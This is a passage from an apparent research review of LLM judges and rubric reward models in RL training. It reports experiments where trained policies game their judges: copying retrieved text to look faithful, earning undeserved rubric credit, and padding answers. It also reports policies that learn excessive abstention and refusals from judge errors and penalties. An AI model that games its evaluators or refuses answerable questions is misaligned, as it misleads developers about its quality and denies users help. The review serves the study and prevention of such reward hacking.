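|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Similar judge without shared lists | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
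| CE-RM, average of four scores | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CE-RM | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The policy trained with shared lists did better on all three tests than the one trained without them. The results also confirm that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well the policy trained on it will perform. CompassJudger averaged 56.5% on five reward-model benchmarks, 21 points below CE-RM, but its policy was only 0.7 points behind on the original Arena-Hard and almost 16 points behind on creative writing. None of the policies was trained with a pairwise judge, so the experiment doesn't test whether pairwise judging is part of the problem.

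Averaging four scores per answer raised all three results. Sampling eight answers and scoring each once worked about as well, given uncertainties of about two points. The second method needs twice as many answers but half as many judgements, so the better choice depends on whether generating or judging answers takes more resources.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that ratings trained better policies than true-or-false verdicts did, although the ratings weren't consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings. Finer scores produce fewer ties, which may make up for some loss of accuracy. Judges that gave the verdict before the critique also tended to train the best policies, possibly because a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict.

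### A shopping assistant tested on customers

Arena-Hard uses a language model as the judge, and that model may share the reward model's biases. Alibaba has instead tested a policy on customers. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform.

The training data came from a month of customer behaviour. A language model turned each record into a conversation. For example, if a customer had compared three products, the conversation had them ask for an explanation of the differences. The customer's later actions, including the final purchase, indicated which response was better. For most pairs, the model made the worse response by adding one fault, such as ignoring an earlier preference. Annotators approved 94.2% of 500 sampled examples.

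E-GenRM writes weighted criteria and scores two responses on each, and a program adds up the scores. During reinforcement learning, the judge earns a reward for the right choice, $R_{\text{choice}}$, and a smaller one for supporting its reasons with evidence:

$$R = R_{\text{choice}} + 0.25\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{F_{A,k}+F_{B,k}}{2}$$

Here $F_{A,k}$ is 1 if the evidence supports the judge's claims about response A under criterion $k$, 0.5 if it partly supports them, and 0 if it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol checks the claims, except for numerical comparisons that can be checked directly against product data. With two criteria, if the evidence supports everything except one claim about B, the average is 0.75, which adds 0.19 to the reward. Unlike RM-NLHF and EnGRICH, this method rewards well-supported reasons even when the final choice is wrong.

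In tests on a 9-billion-parameter version, removing the reward for evidence lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 70.2%. Removing the reward for the choice lowered it to 54.2%. Well-supported statements evidently aren't enough to produce the right choice, since a judge can make true claims about things that don't matter to the customer.

The 27-billion-parameter version chose correctly in 87.4% of 373 test decisions when it used a tool for looking up product information and reviews, which the rival judges didn't have. Without the tool, its accuracy was 82.6%. The best rival, Gemini 3.8 Flash with a rubric written for the dataset, reached 80.4%, or eight fewer correct decisions.

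A scalar model trained on the same pairs from the same base model scored 66.2%. But a general 8-billion-parameter scalar model trained without shopping data scored 76.9%, so the shopping pairs alone were probably too few to train a scalar model well. E-GenRM also learned from assessments written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which the scalar model couldn't use.

Sun and colleagues then used E-GenRM to train the Taobao assistant and compared it with a control in a 14-day online test. Customer satisfaction rose by 2.33 percentage points and the rate of effective assistance by 1.39 points. The reported p-values of 0.008 and 0.043 imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.6 to 4.1 points and 0.04 to 2.7 points. The evidence that satisfaction improved is fairly strong, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

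A benchmark measures whether the judge chooses correctly between prepared responses, while the online test measures how customers react to the trained policy's responses to their own requests. The online test doesn't use the judge's scores, so a policy that had only learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would be unlikely to raise satisfaction.

The test can't show that the criteria caused the improvement, though. The slowest responses also became 18% faster and product cards appeared more often, and customers may have liked either change. Sun and colleagues don't describe the control. If it was the assistant before this training, training with another judge might have produced much of the same gain. In an offline test scored by an in-house model, GRPO training raised the assistant's score from 0.653 to 0.728 with E-GenRM as the judge and to 0.715 with a judge based on Gemini. The scores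 for matching personal preferences, which E-GenRM's last training stage targeted, were almost identical (0.529 and 0.528).

### Copying the source instead of answering

Some policies learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers. Systems that retrieve documents and answer from them are especially prone to this. Developers often score these answers for faithfulness, which is whether the documents support the answer. A sentence copied from a document is perfectly faithful, even if it doesn't answer the question.

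Nagori (*Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, 2026) trained policies on easily computed word-based measures as proxies for the criteria of criteria-guided judges. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, accuracy fell from 0.51 to 0.21, counting only answers that the policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). When a policy stated its answer before copying, the copied text cluttered the response but left the answer intact.

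The policies were never trained on a judge's scores, so the experiment doesn't show that those scores would have led to the same amount of copying. But Nagori argues that a judge without a reference answer would rate the copied text as highly faithful. The average score can also hide the problem. RAGAS, a common tool for measuring faithfulness, returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the starting policy, so its averages left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

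Penalties don't reliably prevent copying. In Nagori's tests, a penalty for bad formatting raised the copy rate to 0.99, compared with 0.27 in runs that used only a cleaning step. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), training with a faithfulness reward raised copying by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened its answers from 74 words to 14. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level but more than doubled refusals, and a penalty on copying made the model decline most questions. Rewarding supported sentences that the policy had written itself worked better. The policy then copied less and wrote more such sentences, according to a checker not used in training.

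A judge's mistakes can also teach a policy to abstain from answering questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran 814 training runs in which models answered factual questions from memory or abstained. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The policy then abstained on 98% of new questions about such capitals, which its overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal. But when a judge rewarded an isolated wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only.

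Yue and Vance avoided the judge's errors by sampling answers from the untrained model and rewarding the policy for giving the most common one. This form of voting needed no judge or labels. The resulting policy earned as much reward as one trained with the correct answers, and it didn't produce the refusals. Voting suits short factual answers, which are easy to count, but not most open-ended requests.

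### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

To find out when a policy is exploiting its judge, researchers can score the same answers with judges that the policy never trained on. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and measured how often all three outside judges rejected that credit:

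| Training judge | Medicine (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39, rising to 65 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21, no upward trend | 19–28, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. The judge made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, it might accept a drug's dose when the criterion also asks for the main side effect. It also assumed things the answer hadn't stated, and accepted related claims in place of the required ones. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges come from OpenAI, so judges from other companies may differ more.

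A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the three outside judges used the rubrics, they preferred the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge to the starting policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without rubrics they preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

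The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a warning, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. As with Meta's early rubrics, it was probably easier to list what to include than what to avoid. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on things to include. This may be why the policy's HealthBench score kept rising even as judges without rubrics came to prefer the starting policy.

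Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people compare the answers, and they trained each setup only once. The outside judges may also share a bias against long answers. Still, the reversal happened with the same judges and the same answers, so the rubrics must account for it.

### Changing the rubric at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, to stop the policy from relying on a few easy ones. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, as with CE-RM's shared lists.

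They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked it every 20 steps on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In medicine without dropout, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed bias in either judge would not explain why the two scores moved in opposite directions, though a bias that depends on the policy's changing style could. The table shows Claude's scores in per cent:

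| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping an ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points more than continuing with dropout. But a developer needs a reliable outside measure to find that peak, and Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

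Unlike averaging, dropout adds noise to the reward on purpose. Suppose two answers each score 6 weighted points above their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of one point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being removed, both answers have an expected lead of 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and about 1.2 for the second. An answer whose lead depends on one criterion therefore gets a much noisier reward than one whose lead is spread across many.

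If the reasoning in the previous section is right, this noise should mostly delay the shortcut. In longer runs, dropout kept its advantage through two passes over the data. When Yang and colleagues compared policies at the same level of undeserved credit, those trained with dropout generally scored higher, which suggests that dropout does more than delay the decline. However, they had only one run per condition and treat their explanation as an intuition.

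Random removal works less well when several criteria measure the same thing. If three criteria are near-duplicates and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together improved the results in both subjects and at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria that separated the answers most lowered the medical score from 28.2% to 27.0%, possibly because the policy was already exploiting those criteria.

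### Finding problems before and during training

To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample answers, and compare the probability that the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric. The gap closes as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, the measure closely followed the outside judges' rubric scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it tracks only how well the policy has learned to write what the rubric asks for.

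Repairing the rubric deals with that problem more directly. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes correcting defects before training begins, and a developer could combine this with dropout. Meta's revised instructions for writing rubrics, described earlier, serve the same purpose. Checking answers with code can also reduce undeserved credit, as in the image experiments, but only for criteria with exact answers.

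People still need to check whether the revised rewards lead to better answers. Novaknown reports that in 18 of the 38 human judgements of Meta's method, researchers rated sections of their own papers. A stronger audit would have independent experts who haven't seen the rubric compare answers from before and after training. They could notice faults the rubric doesn't mention, such as the padding and factual errors in the medical answers.
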